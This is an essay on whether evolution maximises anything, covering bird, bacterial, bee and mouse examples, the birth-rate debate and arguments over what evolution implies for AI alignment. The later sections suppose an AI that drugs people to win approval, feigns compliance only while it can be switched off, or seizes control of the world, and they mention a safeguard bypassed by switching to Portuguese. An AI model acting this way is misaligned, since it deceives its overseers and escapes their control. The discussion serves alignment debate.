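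One of their examples is a bird population with only 100 nest sites. Suppose each breeding bird raises four young, and half of all birds, old and young, survive the winter. Each spring 250 birds then compete for the 100 sites, and the losers disappear. A mutant that is better at gathering food and raises five young will at first multiply by 1.2 a year. Once all the birds are like this, 300 of them compete for the same 100 sites. Evolution has maximised their ability to gather food, but the number of breeding birds hasn't changed, the growth rate is back to zero, and a bird's chance of getting a site has dropped from 40% to 33%.

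The condition also implies that if type Y can invade type X, and type Z can invade type Y, then Z can invade X. Trees and bushes satisfy this requirement, since there are only two types and trees always win. The bacteria on the agar plates violate it, because toxin-makers invade sensitive cells and resistant cells invade toxin-makers, but resistant cells cannot invade sensitive ones. A single number can't describe the bacteria's environment because toxin and scarce nutrients both matter, and a different strain copes best with each.

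Metz and colleagues call the condition a rather special property. They suspect that optimisation principles turn up so often in published models because modellers, knowingly or not, build their models that way. Rohr and Loeuille (2022) conclude from several earlier works that evolution only rarely optimises ecological systems. These are judgements about theory, and nobody has surveyed species to find out how many meet the condition. Metz and colleagues' 2008 paper also leaves open which biological mechanisms satisfy it.

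Biologists who assume that evolution maximises something often get good answers. Gyllenberg, Metz and Service (2011), in *When do optimisation arguments make evolutionary sense?*, accept this and describe the optimisation literature as imprecise more than wrong. They say its results apply less widely than claimed and have been tested only within that narrower range. This defence seems reasonable for predicting the strength of a bone, but it gives much less support to the idea that selection raised one quantity throughout the history of a species.

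### Selection towards extinction

Darwin thought that natural selection would "never produce in a being anything injurious to itself". Even where an optimisation principle exists, this can be badly wrong for a population. In a model that Parvinen and Dieckmann analysed, consumers live on a food species, and the growth rate of a consumer type is

ρ = esN − m

Here s is how intensively the consumer harvests, N is the average density of the food, e is how efficiently the consumer turns food into offspring, and m is its death rate. Harvesting more intensively is always an advantage, so evolution maximises s. As long as the consumers persist, their long-run growth rate is zero, so N = m/(es). If s doubles, the average density of the food halves.

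Individuals of the food species in the model need others of their species to reproduce. In the worked example, the food's density settles at 1 without consumers, but the species dies out if its density ever falls below 0.125. As s increases, the numbers of consumers and food start to rise and fall. Selection favours harder harvesting at every step, until a boom in consumers leaves too little food for the species to recover and both species go extinct.

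*Putting theory to the test* reports a similar outcome in laboratory populations of the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The bacteria release an enzyme that digests protein outside the cell, where their neighbours can share the food. Mutants that release no enzyme cannot grow alone on protein, but they outgrow the enzyme-makers when the two are mixed. The experimenters kept the bacteria in chemostats, vessels with a constant flow of fresh medium. Enzyme-makers on their own formed a stable population. With mutants present, density fell steeply in all four replicates, and in three of them the population collapsed completely. The fourth survived at a very low density, presumably because of further mutations.

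Four vessels are a small sample, and the researchers chose a diet that made the enzyme essential. But the collapse matched their model's prediction, and *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* mentions crashes and even extinctions after cheats spread in laboratory populations of another bacterium, *Myxococcus xanthus*.

### "Leave more copies than your rivals"

Someone who believes that selection optimises one thing can accept all these examples and reply that the criterion never changed. Trees replaced bushes, resistant cells replaced toxin-makers and cheats replaced enzyme-makers because, in every case, the winners left more copies than their rivals.

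This criterion does make predictions. A gene that keeps a bush short, to the benefit of the forest, should lose out to a gene for growing a trunk. Resistance to colicin should spread where the toxin is common and decline where it is absent. Cheats should keep gaining on enzyme-makers even as the whole population in the vessel shrinks. Someone who assumed that selection works for the good of the population would get the first and last predictions wrong.

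We can't use the criterion to predict which type will win unless we know which types are already there. Nor can we use it to predict whether mean fitness will rise or fall, or whether the population will ever settle down. We also have to specify a time span. Brendan Bohannan, one of Kerr's co-authors, described to Stanford University an idea called "survival of the weakest", which the group was then starting to test. If resistant cells grew faster, they would wipe out the toxin-makers sooner. Without toxin-makers to keep them in check, sensitive cells would displace the resistant ones. The strain that leaves the most copies today may therefore have fewer descendants next month than if it had grown more slowly.

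Game theory can reconcile the two sides. In rock-paper-scissors, each player has a fixed utility function, preferring winning to losing, but the players can cycle through the three moves forever without raising any score for the game as a whole. Similarly, each competing type can have a constant standard of success even though the population has none. Yudkowsky's claim that selection acted around "this one thing and nothing else" is defensible if it means that the same standard applied to every type (leaving aside genes that conflict within one body). But the bacteria are a counterexample if the claim means that evolution kept pushing populations towards higher values of some fixed quantity.

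### AI agents that compete with each other

Developers sometimes train AI agents, such as AlphaGo, by having them play against each other. The rule for rewarding them stays fixed while their opponents keep changing. Sotala thought the bacteria were more like a version of AlphaGo that is rewarded for winning until it wins consistently, then for losing until it loses consistently, and then for winning again.

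That comparison doesn't fit the biology, because bacteria that gave up the toxin never gained by leaving fewer copies. The toxin was no longer worth producing once every remaining competitor was immune, much as a Go tactic stops working when every opponent knows how to answer it. The rule for success in competitive training closely matches the one in frequency-dependent selection.

A program that plays against copies of itself in a game without draws wins half its games on average, however good it becomes, just as relative fitness always averages 1. To measure its improvement, developers have to test it against a fixed opponent, such as a saved copy from last month. In Go, a player who beats strong opponents will usually beat weak ones, so these tests can show skill building up. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that trains only against its latest rival may learn paper to beat rock, then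 scissors to beat paper, then rock again, beating its predecessor every time without getting any better.

Developers can reduce the danger by keeping old versions among the opponents, so that a program that forgets how to beat rock soon loses to it. They can also restore a saved copy if training goes wrong. In Kerr's flasks, nothing could bring back the sensitive cells once they had died out, so nothing was left to beat the resistant ones. A constant reward for winning is therefore not enough to make competing agents steadily more capable. They also need a game in which the skills that beat new opponents still work against old ones, or training that keeps testing them against both.

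## Bees and gene conflict: whether organisms act as if maximising something

Even if selection does not push a population towards higher values of any fixed quantity, it could produce organisms that each act as if they were maximising one. The leading candidate for that quantity is inclusive fitness. Honeybees are a good test because nearly all the females in a colony give up breeding and stop one another from breeding.

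### Hamilton's rule

The condition for helping a full sibling, ½b > c, is one case of a general rule that Hamilton published in 1964. A gene that leads an animal to give up c offspring so that another animal gains b will spread if

rb > c

where r is the relatedness between the two. Giving up one offspring so that the recipient gains three, which pays between full siblings, does not pay between first cousins, because rb is then only 0.375. The cousin would have to gain more than eight.

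Relatedness usually comes from family ties, but it also has a broader statistical definition. *Hamilton's rule, inclusive fitness maximization, and the goal of individual behaviour* (Okasha and Martens, 2016) uses a model in which animals meet in pairs and some carry a gene for helping. In this model, r is the chance that a helper's partner is a helper, minus the chance that a non-helper's partner is one. Suppose a fifth of the animals are helpers, and 60% of helpers but only 10% of non-helpers have a helping partner. Then r is 0.5. If the cost and benefit are the same as before, and each animal would have one offspring without any helping, helpers average 1.8 offspring and non-helpers 1.3. The helpers' share then rises from 20% to about 26% in a generation.

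### Why a worker might eat her sisters' eggs

Male bees develop from unfertilised eggs, so they have a mother but no father. A honeybee worker does not mate, but she can lay unfertilised eggs. Her son would carry half her genes. She is less closely related to the colony's other males, and how much less depends on how many times the queen mated.

If the queen mated once, two workers share all their father's genes and on average half of their mother's, so they are related by 0.75. A sister passes half her genes to her son, so a worker is related to him by 0.375. She is related to her brothers, the queen's sons, by only 0.25. If the queen mated several times, many of the workers are half-sisters, so a worker's average relatedness to her sisters and their sons falls, but her relatedness to her brothers stays the same because males have no father.

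| Queen's matings | Other workers | Other workers' sons | Queen's sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Very many | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

Honeybee queens mate with about ten males. As a result, a worker who destroys another worker's egg, so that the colony raises a queen's son in its place, replaces a male related to her by 0.15 with one related by 0.25. If the queen had mated only once, the worker would be replacing a closer relative (0.375) with a more distant one (0.25). Hamilton's rule therefore predicts that workers will destroy each other's eggs when the queen has mated more than twice, provided the eggs don't differ in any other way that matters.

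### What the bees do

Biologists predicted worker policing, in which workers kill each other's eggs, before they observed it. Ratnieks and Wenseleers (2008) recount in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond* that Christopher Starr proposed the idea in 1984 and Ratnieks built a genetic model of it in 1988. A year later, Ratnieks and a colleague reported the behaviour in honeybees.

In experiments, workers killed about 98% of worker-laid eggs and about half of queen-laid eggs. Killing that many of the queen's eggs would make policing very wasteful, but the experimenters had moved the eggs with forceps, mostly into unrelated colonies. *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs* measured losses among eggs left where the queen laid them. Over two days, workers removed only 9.6% of the queen's eggs in cells for males and 4.1% of those in cells for workers, and queens soon replaced most of the removed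 eggs.

Policing also seems to deter workers from laying. Ratnieks and Wenseleers start from a colony without policing, in which a worker who lays eggs stops doing other work. The more layers there are, the less a worker gains by joining them. In a large colony the proportion of layers should settle at

(1 − r) / (1 + r)

where r is the relatedness among workers. This gives 14% for a once-mated queen and 54% for honeybees. In honeybee colonies with a queen, at most one worker in a thousand lays eggs. In colonies that have lost their queen, policing stops and about 40% do.

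A similar calculation works for *Melipona*, a genus of stingless bees whose queens mate once. The larvae grow in identical sealed cells, so the workers cannot use food to control which ones become queens. If each larva developed so as to maximise its own inclusive fitness, 20% would become queens. Up to 20% do, although a colony needs only one or two new queens a year, and the workers kill the surplus queens. Behaviour that fits individuals maximising their own inclusive fitness can therefore be bad for the colony.

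Comparisons between species fit the prediction less well. In *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, Hammond and Keller (2004) found no significant link between relatedness and the proportion of males that were workers' sons across 50 species of ants, bees and wasps. In 43 of the species, workers were more closely related to each other's sons than to the queen's, yet in 30 of those 43 they produced less than a tenth of the males. The pattern within four ant species also contradicted the prediction. Workers in three of the four adjust the colony's ratio of males to females as relatedness predicts, so they can apparently detect relatedness but do not use it to determine whose sons are raised. Hammond and Keller think efficiency matters more, because workers that lay eggs do less for the colony and produce more eggs than it can raise.

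A larger analysis by Wenseleers and Ratnieks did find the link. Across 90 species, workers' sons made up 0.14% of males where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, and 14% where the reverse was true. The difference held after allowing for shared ancestry between species. But Wenseleers and Ratnieks accept that relatedness leaves much of the variation unexplained, and that workers also police each other in some species whose queens mate once, such as the European hornet.

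Policing for efficiency is consistent with Hamilton's rule, which includes costs and benefits as well as relatedness. But it makes the rule harder to test, because biologists can work out relatedness from genetic samples, whereas they have rarely measured how much a laying worker harms her colony. The honeybee evidence is strong because biologists used relatedness alone to predict a behaviour that nobody had yet reported.

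### Grafen's case for inclusive fitness

Grafen (2006), in *Optimization of inclusive fitness*, tried to prove that, in general, selection produces organisms that act as if maximising their inclusive fitness. The proof links equations for how gene frequencies change to a mathematical description of an imaginary decision-maker who knows the odds, learns correctly from evidence and picks the best available action. Grafen showed that selection changes gene frequencies in the direction of higher inclusive fitness. If no available mutation could spread, every individual is doing what the imaginary decision-maker would do. The proof does not imply that the population's mean fitness rises.

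It needs several assumptions. The effects of different animals' actions on an individual's offspring must add up, so that a second helper contributes as much as the first. An action's effects must depend only on the animal that performs it. All individuals must face the same range of situations, and an individual's fitness must not depend on how common its type is. Grafen says that additivity is not realistic in general, but it is a reasonable approximation when the effects on fitness are small.

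One of Grafen's own examples shows that counting daughters can give the wrong answer. In some wasps and bees, sisters build a nest together. Suppose a female could give up her own two daughters so that her sister has four instead of two. A niece counts for three-quarters as much as a daughter, so she would lose 2 and gain 1.5, and helping looks like a mistake. But suppose four daughters together have a 60% chance of founding a nest, while two have a 10% chance. Counted in successful nests, she would lose 0.1 and gain 0.75 × 0.5, or 0.375. Helping is then worthwhile, because a third and fourth daughter add more to the chance of a nest than the first two did.

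### When the benefits do not add up

Okasha and Martens propose a test of the "as if" claim. It compares the behaviour that evolves with the Nash equilibria for rational players who have a given utility function and face the same situation. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which neither player could do better by changing alone. If the evolved behaviour always matches the equilibria, animals evolve to behave as if maximising that utility function.

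Take two full siblings, with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1. A player who cared only about their own offspring would never help, since helping always costs them one. Yet helping evolves, because rb is 1.5. If players instead count their own offspring plus half of their sibling's, helping beats not helping by 0.5 whatever the sibling does. The test comes out in favour of inclusive fitness. (This score includes help received as well as help given, which is the double counting that Wild and West warn against. Here it is harmless, because it adds the same amount to both options.)

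Now suppose the benefits overlap, so that each sibling loses 0.4 offspring when both help. This could happen if both bring food to a brood that can eat only so much. The table gives one sibling's score under three rules.

| This sibling, the other | Own offspring | Own plus half the other's | Grafen's 1979 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps, helps | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Does not, helps | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
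| Helps, does not | −1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Does not, does not | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If p is the share of helpers in the population, a helper has on average 0.3 − 0.2p more offspring than a non-helper. That is always positive, so everyone ends up helping. But a player who maximises the inclusive fitness score will not always help, because when the other sibling helps, not helping scores 2.5 and helping scores 2.4. Maximising the score therefore wrongly predicts an equilibrium in which players help five times out of six.

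The score in the last column, which Grafen proposed in 1979, gives the right answer. It is a weighted average of what the animal would get if its partner did the same as it does (weight r) and what it gets given what the partner actually does (weight 1 − r). This works because relatives often carry the same gene, so they often behave alike.

It also works with some frequency dependence. If two helpers together produce a bonus, helping may spread only once it is common enough. With a cost of 2, a benefit of 3 and a bonus of 0.8 to each, helping among full siblings spreads only when helpers make up more than 25% of the population. Grafen's 1979 score gives exactly that threshold, while the inclusive fitness score gives about 42%.

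Defenders of inclusive fitness point out that a more general version of Hamilton's rule, rB > C, holds even when benefits interact. B and C are then average effects, estimated statistically from the whole population. In the brood example, rB − C equals 0.3 − 0.2p, which is correct. But Okasha and Martens object that these averages change as helping spreads, and a goal that changes with gene frequencies would make the "as if" claim trivial. *Inclusive Fitness and Game Theory*, which defends the theory, has the same limitation. Its method can turn any symmetric game into an additive one, but the payoffs in the new game depend on frequency.

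In Okasha and Martens's model, a fixed utility function exists, but it is not inclusive fitness as they define it. They leave open whether any such function exists when animals have many partners or the genetics are more realistic. Even in their model, the function exists only if relatedness stays constant while the behaviour evolves, which is not always the case.

### Several utility functions for one behaviour

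In the version where benefits simply add up, Grafen's 1979 score and Hamilton's original definition, which leaves out the help an animal receives, both work as well as inclusive fitness. Under all three, helping beats not helping by 0.5. Someone watching the siblings could not tell which function they were "really" maximising. Inclusive fitness makes the behaviour look like affection for a relative, while Grafen's score makes it look more like asking what would happen if one's sibling did the same.

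*Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy* (Paternotte 2020) shows that Grafen's score works in every symmetric game with two players and two options. Paternotte also argues that a utility function can include the changing averages B and C. These depend on the chance that a helper's partner is also a helper, and it seems odd that an animal that doesn't help would care about that chance. Paternotte replies that relatedness is a population statistic too, and that the weights in a utility function need not be things anyone cares about. This answers the objection that the utility function is odd but not the objection that it is trivial, because the chance that a helper meets a helper must change as helping spreads, while relatedness can stay constant.

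Paternotte offers a three-option game as a case where Grafen's score fails, but the example doesn't establish a mismatch between selection and rational play. In this game, the most cooperative type spreads only if it is already common enough, and the threshold depends on relatedness. Full cooperation is an equilibrium for rational players at any relatedness, and by Paternotte's own formulas, a population made up entirely of the most cooperative type is also stable at any relatedness. The example doesn't show that the score works for three options either.

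### Genes in conflict inside one body

All this assumes that the organism is the right thing to treat as a maximiser. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha argues that we can treat an organism this way only if it has "unity of purpose", meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to one overall goal, its fitness.

The t haplotype in house mice, a block of linked genes covering about a third of one chromosome, is a clear exception. A male with one copy typically passes it to 90% or more of his offspring, instead of the normal half, because the block's genes impair the sperm that lack it. Mice that inherit two copies usually die as embryos, and in the variants where they survive, the males are sterile.

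Suppose a male and a female each carry one copy of the same lethal t haplotype. With fair inheritance, a quarter of their embryos would have two copies and die. If the male passes on his copy 90% of the time, 45% die. The distortion harms the male's reproduction whenever he mates with another carrier, but it helps the t haplotype spread. In a simple model with random mating and no other harm to carriers, it spreads until two-thirds of adults carry it and a fifth of all embryos die. Wild populations usually have fewer carriers than that, which suggests that the haplotype also harms carriers in other ways.

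No single utility function for the mouse would explain both its warm coat and the damage to its sperm. Plants have a similar conflict. They inherit their mitochondria, the parts of the cell that release energy, mostly through the mother. Some mitochondrial genes stop a plant from making working pollen. The plant then can't father offspring, but this can help those genes, which pollen rarely passes on.

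Genes can also conflict over how to treat relatives. In some species, a gene's activity depends on which parent it came from. If an organism can help a half-sibling with the same mother, again at a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, selection favours helping for genes from the mother, where r is ½, but not for genes from the father, where r is 0. For a gene that works the same way whichever parent it came from, r is ¼, so the benefit weighted by r is 0.75, slightly less than the cost, and selection does not favour helping.

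Robert Wilson, reviewing *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, objects that if a single exception destroyed unity of purpose, hardly any organism would have it. He suggests treating unity as a matter of degree, as we do with people, who remain agents despite conflicting desires. Grafen explains why organisms are often highly unified. Building a complicated organ takes many genes, and most genes in an animal are inherited in the same way and so gain from the same outcomes. A few genes inherited differently are unlikely to build anything elaborate, and selection on the rest of the genome tends to suppress them. We can therefore treat a mouse as a single maximiser when studying its eyes but not its sperm.

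### How far fitness resembles utility

Economists describe people as choosing the available action with the highest utility, and biologists describe selection as favouring the available trait with the highest fitness. The formulas look almost identical. In *Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility*, Schulz (2014) separates two claims behind the comparison: that fitness and utility often rank options in the same order, and that they play the same role in biology and economics.

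Schulz finds the claim about ranking plausible in many cases, since an animal that prefers what helps it reproduce will tend to leave more offspring. The claim is less plausible for a species that learns from others. Schulz cites work by the philosopher Kim Sterelny and others on how a taste for what is popular or entertaining can spread among people even if it doesn't help them reproduce.

The claim that fitness and utility do the same job has deeper problems. Selection improves existing traits in small steps and can get stuck before reaching the best one, whereas the economist's ideal chooser considers every option. Fitness and utility also have different scales. A fitness of 2 means two expected offspring, both before and after any change in the environment. Utilities only represent one set of preferences, so we could multiply the earlier scores for coffee, tea and no drink by ten and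 predict the same choices.

Prairie dogs can cope with extreme temperatures by evolving tolerance or by digging tunnels where the temperature is steadier, and biologists can compare the expected offspring in each case. Standard economic theory allows no such comparison when a person's preferences change. Suppose someone wants a new car but learns to prefer keeping the old one and the savings. The theory cannot tell us whether this person now has more utility than buying the car would have given them before, because the two sets of preferences have no common scale. Schulz concludes that selection and rational choice lead to the same outcome only if they rank the options the same way, any utilities from different sets of preferences are comparable, and the best nearby option is also the best overall.

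### What "as if" leaves out

In a 2024 Big Biology podcast interview, *Does a porpoise have a purpose?*, Okasha distinguishes an agent with a goal in mind from a "rational agent" in the economist's sense, which only has to choose consistently. He compares talk of what a cell wants to saying that a suitcase doesn't want to close. Such talk may be useful but isn't literally true. Even if we could perfectly predict the behaviour of an animal, or one of our ancestors, by treating it as if it were maximising something, that wouldn't show what it wanted.

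To police eggs, a worker bee only has to react to some difference between the queen's eggs and other workers' eggs. She doesn't need to know how many times her mother mated. In southern Africa, workers of the Cape honeybee enter colonies of a neighbouring subspecies and lay eggs there. The host workers leave the eggs alone and raise the offspring of these unrelated intruders. Ratnieks and Wenseleers suggest that the eggs may chemically resemble a queen's. Inclusive fitness explains why workers police eggs at all, but predicting this failure requires knowing what cue they use.

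## Contraception and family size: whether people pursue what selection favoured

Unlike worker bees, which cannot know why selection favoured policing eggs, people can look up what inclusive fitness is. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise that few people care about it. Soares argued in 2022 that when humans became able to reason about the consequences of eating and mating, they kept their old motives and invented condoms. Yudkowsky, also in 2022, dated the break between human behaviour and what selection favoured to the late burst of new technology, including contraception, which arrived much faster than selection could respond.

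### Sucralose and sperm banks

The two returned to the subject in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which uses the example of sucralose, a sweetener that contains no energy. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains that prehistoric people who sought out energy-rich food were more likely to survive, but selection favoured enjoyment of sugar rather than a desire for energy. That enjoyment led people to energy while sweet food was nourishing, but their descendants can make food with the taste and without the calories. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares uses Oreos and Doritos to argue that a small difference between what people were pursuing and what was good for them became a large one after a "technological upgrade".

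The same could happen with an AI. Suppose developers reward it for whatever makes people express approval. While the AI is weak, its best way to win approval is to be helpful. With more power, it might find that drugging people works better.

Children are a harder case for Yudkowsky and Soares, because so many people want them. In *A lot of people want kids*, a page of the book's online supplement, they reply that hardly anyone tries to have as many as possible. People compete much harder for promotions and Ivy League places than for chances to donate sperm or eggs, and sperm and egg banks have to pay their donors. A father of two whose donations led to twenty more births would have eleven times as many biological children without raising any more. Most tyrants could have had thousands of children but did not try.

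On the same page, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery, preventing every illness without changing the child's personality. They expect that parents would welcome it once it had proved safe and cheap. They conclude that people want children and families, and that hardly anyone wants to propagate DNA.

### Foragers limited their families too

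Sotala agrees that people do not pursue fitness as such, but denies that contraception departs from what selection favoured. The desire for sex was never enough to produce descendants, because a human baby needs years of care and will die if neglected. Selection therefore also had to favour wanting children and wanting to protect them. People have always weighed these desires against others, and they could limit how many children they raised long before the pill. Anthropologists report that the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of the 141 births in one study ended in infanticide. The Tapirapé of central Brazil allowed three children per family.

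How many children people wanted depended largely on how much of a burden children were. Foraging parents have to carry small children from camp to camp, and their children remain dependent well into their teens. Farmers' children start work early, and relatives often help look after them, so farmers have far more children than neighbouring foragers do. Sotala thinks people evolved a complicated way of weighing such things and that it still works as it always has. Raising children today may simply be more like raising them as a forager than as a farmer. Even now, most people have children or want them. In a 2022 survey that Sotala cites, 22% of respondents neither had children nor wanted any.

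The forager evidence shows that people have long been able to limit their families. It is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because having a small family can be the best way to leave descendants. Suppose a foraging woman who keeps eight babies loses six because she cannot carry and feed them all, while a woman who keeps five loses two. The first has two surviving children and the second has three, so selection could favour restraint, and even infanticide. In a rich country nearly every child survives, and many couples could raise more than they do. They may be weighing their desires just as foragers did, but they no longer have close to the number of children that selection would favour.

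One commenter made a similar reply to Sotala, writing that the argument is that old desires persist while their consequences change, so it doesn't require new desires to appear from nowhere. An AI might please people only because they can switch it off and it has to stay on to get something else it wants. If they could no longer switch it off, its desires would be the same but its behaviour would be very different.

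Sotala accepted this version of the argument but still rejects the claim that human history gives us strong reason to expect an AI's behaviour to end up unrecognisably far from its training. This seems fair, because most people still put great effort into looking after their children, which is one of the things selection favoured most consistently. Humans would have to have strayed further from what selection favoured to be a precedent for a complete break.

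### Eight billion people and falling birth rates

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell goes further than Sotala and counts humans as a triumph for evolution, measured by the number of copies of human genes. By that measure, humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical great ape species. With about eight billion people alive, that implies fewer than 800,000 animals in a typical ape species, which is roughly right. On this view, Soares is complaining about a detail of the design when only the number of gene copies matters. A creature that thought only about fitness might well have reproduced less.

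Cannell also argues that if intelligence often led species to stop reproducing, we should expect to find the ruins of some that did. This argument adds little, because the lack of such ruins may just mean that humans are the only species to have built a technological civilisation.

The main objection to Cannell's count is that selection does not work to increase it. A gene spreads by gaining a larger share of the population, even if the whole population does worse as a result, as the trees and bushes did. Critics add that the people freest to choose their family size tend to have fewer children than others, so their genes lose share. Cannell answers that the exact definition matters only if humans fail under some reasonable one.

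Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, proposes an even broader standard. Natural selection, in a broad sense, favours whatever tends to exist, including genes, rocks and ideas. By this standard, humanity may be doing astonishingly well, because it has some chance of spreading to other galaxies and lasting a very long time. But surviving and gathering resources help with almost any goal, so the fact that a species does both tells us little about what it wants. An AI that killed everyone and then filled the galaxy would also succeed by this standard. Grace's standard may give us reason to expect that advanced AI will be good at lasting, but not that it will do what its makers intended.

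Human reproductive success looks less impressive when measured by birth rates than by population size. According to the book's supplement, births per woman fell in every region of the world between 1950 and 2023. In the most industrialised regions, they fell from three or four to two or fewer. The world average in 2023 was still about 2.3, slightly above the roughly 2.1 needed to keep a population steady.

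Some of Cannell's readers expect selection to reverse the decline, because people who want large families will leave more descendants who also want them. In a simple model, 5% of a population average three surviving children per woman, the rest average 1.6, and children always take after their parents in family size. The population shrinks for four generations, to 64% of its original size. In the fifth, the large-family type becomes the majority. By the seventh, after roughly two centuries, there are more people than at the start.

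If a third of the children from large families adopt the majority's habits when they grow up, the large-family group only just replaces itself, and the total falls towards 17.5% of its original size. So selection could restore high birth rates only if the wish for a large family passes reliably from parents to children, and only over a period in which much else is likely to change.

### Three ways to score the same history

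Much of the dispute comes from the choice of measure.

| Measure | Facts it rests on | Result for humans |
|---|---|---|
| Copies so far | Eight billion people, against under 800,000 in a typical ape species | Enormous success |
| Present behaviour | Most people have or want children, but industrialised regions average two or fewer births per woman | Partial match with fitness |
| Explicit desire | Many people want children, but hardly anyone wants as many copies of their genes as possible | Almost no match |

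Soares tests the last measure by asking whether you would agree to be killed if something else then used your atoms to spread your genes as widely as possible. Someone who wanted fitness above all would eagerly accept, but most people would be appalled. Soares hopes that nobody will dispute this much. He treats the idea that the future would go badly if AIs cared about goodness only as much as we care about fitness as a separate and more controversial claim.

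For AI, the number of copies so far is the least informative of the three measures. It corresponds to how useful an AI has been up to now, and an AI that pleases people only while they can switch it off would score perfectly. Explicit desire is relevant but incomplete, because a person who has never thought about genes may still raise several children. The most important measure is how a system behaves once it has options that it lacked in training, and on this humans have a mixed record.

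Cannell's optimism also depends on there being many people. People vary, so if some lose interest in children, the genes of those who haven't will become more common. In a later written debate, Cannell conceded that this protection would be missing if a single AI suddenly took over the world, and compared that to giving one medieval person magical control over everything. Cannell put the chance that the resulting world would still score reasonably well for human genes at only 50% to 90%, and called this a high risk of disaster. This is a large concession, because a sudden takeover by one AI is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

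### What a genome can and cannot specify

A critic writing in 2026 objects to the thought experiment about DNA-free children on the grounds that selection spreads heritable traits, whatever molecule carries them. An animal that kept several spare copies of its genome in every cell would make more DNA with very few extra resources, but it would gain no fitness. Parents who chose the treatment would therefore not give up fitness, provided the new machinery passed their traits on to their grandchildren.

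This is a good objection to the example, but the conclusion can hold without the example. Adoptive parents love children who inherited none of their traits. There is also no correct way to extend the history of selection to a case that has never arisen. Every winner so far has had genes made of DNA or RNA, so "selection favours copies of these molecules" and "selection favours any inherited pattern that lasts" fit the record equally well.

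The same critic's more important point is that selection acts on genomes, while each brain develops and learns in its own surroundings. A genome could hardly specify an idea as abstract as inclusive fitness and ensure that every adult adopts it as a goal. Selection's failure to instil that goal is then weak evidence about AI training, which adjusts the network itself.

One answer is that a less abstract concept would have been enough, since our ancestors understood what grandchildren were. A person who planned everything around having many grandchildren would promote their genetic fitness far more reliably than someone with the usual mixture of curiosity, laziness and ambition, yet few people are like that. The critic's side can respond that genes may have no simple way to strengthen that one desire, whereas language models already have some concept of kindness that training can build on.

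Yudkowsky and Soares accept the difference between genomes and networks but draw the opposite lesson. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another page of the supplement, they put the human genome at three billion DNA bases, or about 750 megabytes. Meta's Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion numbers, all of which training can change. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, about a thousand times as much as the genome.

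They suspect that the small genome made people nicer. Our ancestors needed to look like good friends, and the genome was too small to hold a complete guide to when lying was safe. It was simpler for people to really care about their friends. A large network has room to store an enormous number of friendly conversational patterns with no friendliness behind them. This is a guess about which solutions training tends to find, and we can't settle it from the history of one ape species, though experiments on trained networks might help us do so.

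### Does evolution show that alignment is hard?

Alignment is the task of making an AI pursue what its makers intend. The philosopher Will MacAskill, reviewing the book in 2025, thought evolution a fine analogy for giving laypeople the gist of how training works, and for showing that you do not automatically get what you trained for in new conditions. But he thought it misled people about how hard alignment is. AI developers will be trying to make systems that keep pursuing the intended goals in unfamiliar surroundings, whereas no such aim guided evolution to make creatures that would go on maximising fitness. Developers can test an AI in a wide range of situations, including ones chosen to bring out its worst behaviour. They can shape a single mind in detail and partly inspect its workings. They can also train against a general desire to replicate or gain power, which selection strongly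 rewarded.

Jeremy Gillen, who works on AI safety, replied that MacAskill had left out most of the book's argument. In Gillen's reading, evolution supports only the first step, that training affects preferences in complicated, poorly understood ways. The claim that alignment is very hard also needs the premises that some of these complications are difficult to notice or repair, and that some appear only after an AI has thought for a long time, revised its own views or built other AIs. MacAskill's list of differences concerns whether developers can find and fix the complications, and does not refute the first step.

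In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI, makes a similar argument without appealing to evolution. He argues that training for success tends to produce a mind with many internal drives whose combined effect happens to be success in training. Today's AIs show signs of this, he says, and developers' repairs seem to cover up faults without fixing their causes. His example is a restriction that holds until the user starts writing in Portuguese.

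One respondent to Gillen's defence pointed out that the book itself doesn't carefully separate a single round of training from the whole process of developing an AI, so MacAskill could hardly be blamed for conflating them. Gillen seems right about what the full argument requires. But once the argument depends on its other premises, MacAskill's main complaint about the analogy stands too. Nobody was testing and correcting what evolution produced, so we can't learn from it whether testing and correction would work. MacAskill later asked Bensinger how anyone could be so confident that all the safety work now possible would be insufficient, and any good answer will have to come from work on AI.

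The economist Robin Hanson, in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, objects that the book's reasoning would also give us reason to fear our descendants, because selection and training will change them too, in ways we cannot predict. A commenter replied that most ways of banging iron together do not make an engine, but a knowledgeable engineer can change an engine's design without ruining it. Similarly, the commenter argued, people who value joy can deliberately raise others who value it. This reply works for change that somebody is steering, but Hanson expects human culture to change people's values fairly quickly too, and nobody designs most of that change.

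### Why birth rates say nothing about speed

Human history shows that selecting for a result need not produce a mind that wants it, even when that mind can understand both the result and the selection process. This is a reason not to assume that an AI trained to be helpful must want to help. But we can't infer from it how often an AI's wants will differ from what it was trained to do, or by how much.

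The gap between what people pursue and what selection favoured also gives no reason to expect a fast capability gain. Honeybees that raise the offspring of Cape bee intruders also behave in ways that don't serve their fitness, and this did not require any bee to become more capable. Conversely, people could have gone to the Moon even if they had wanted as many grandchildren as possible.

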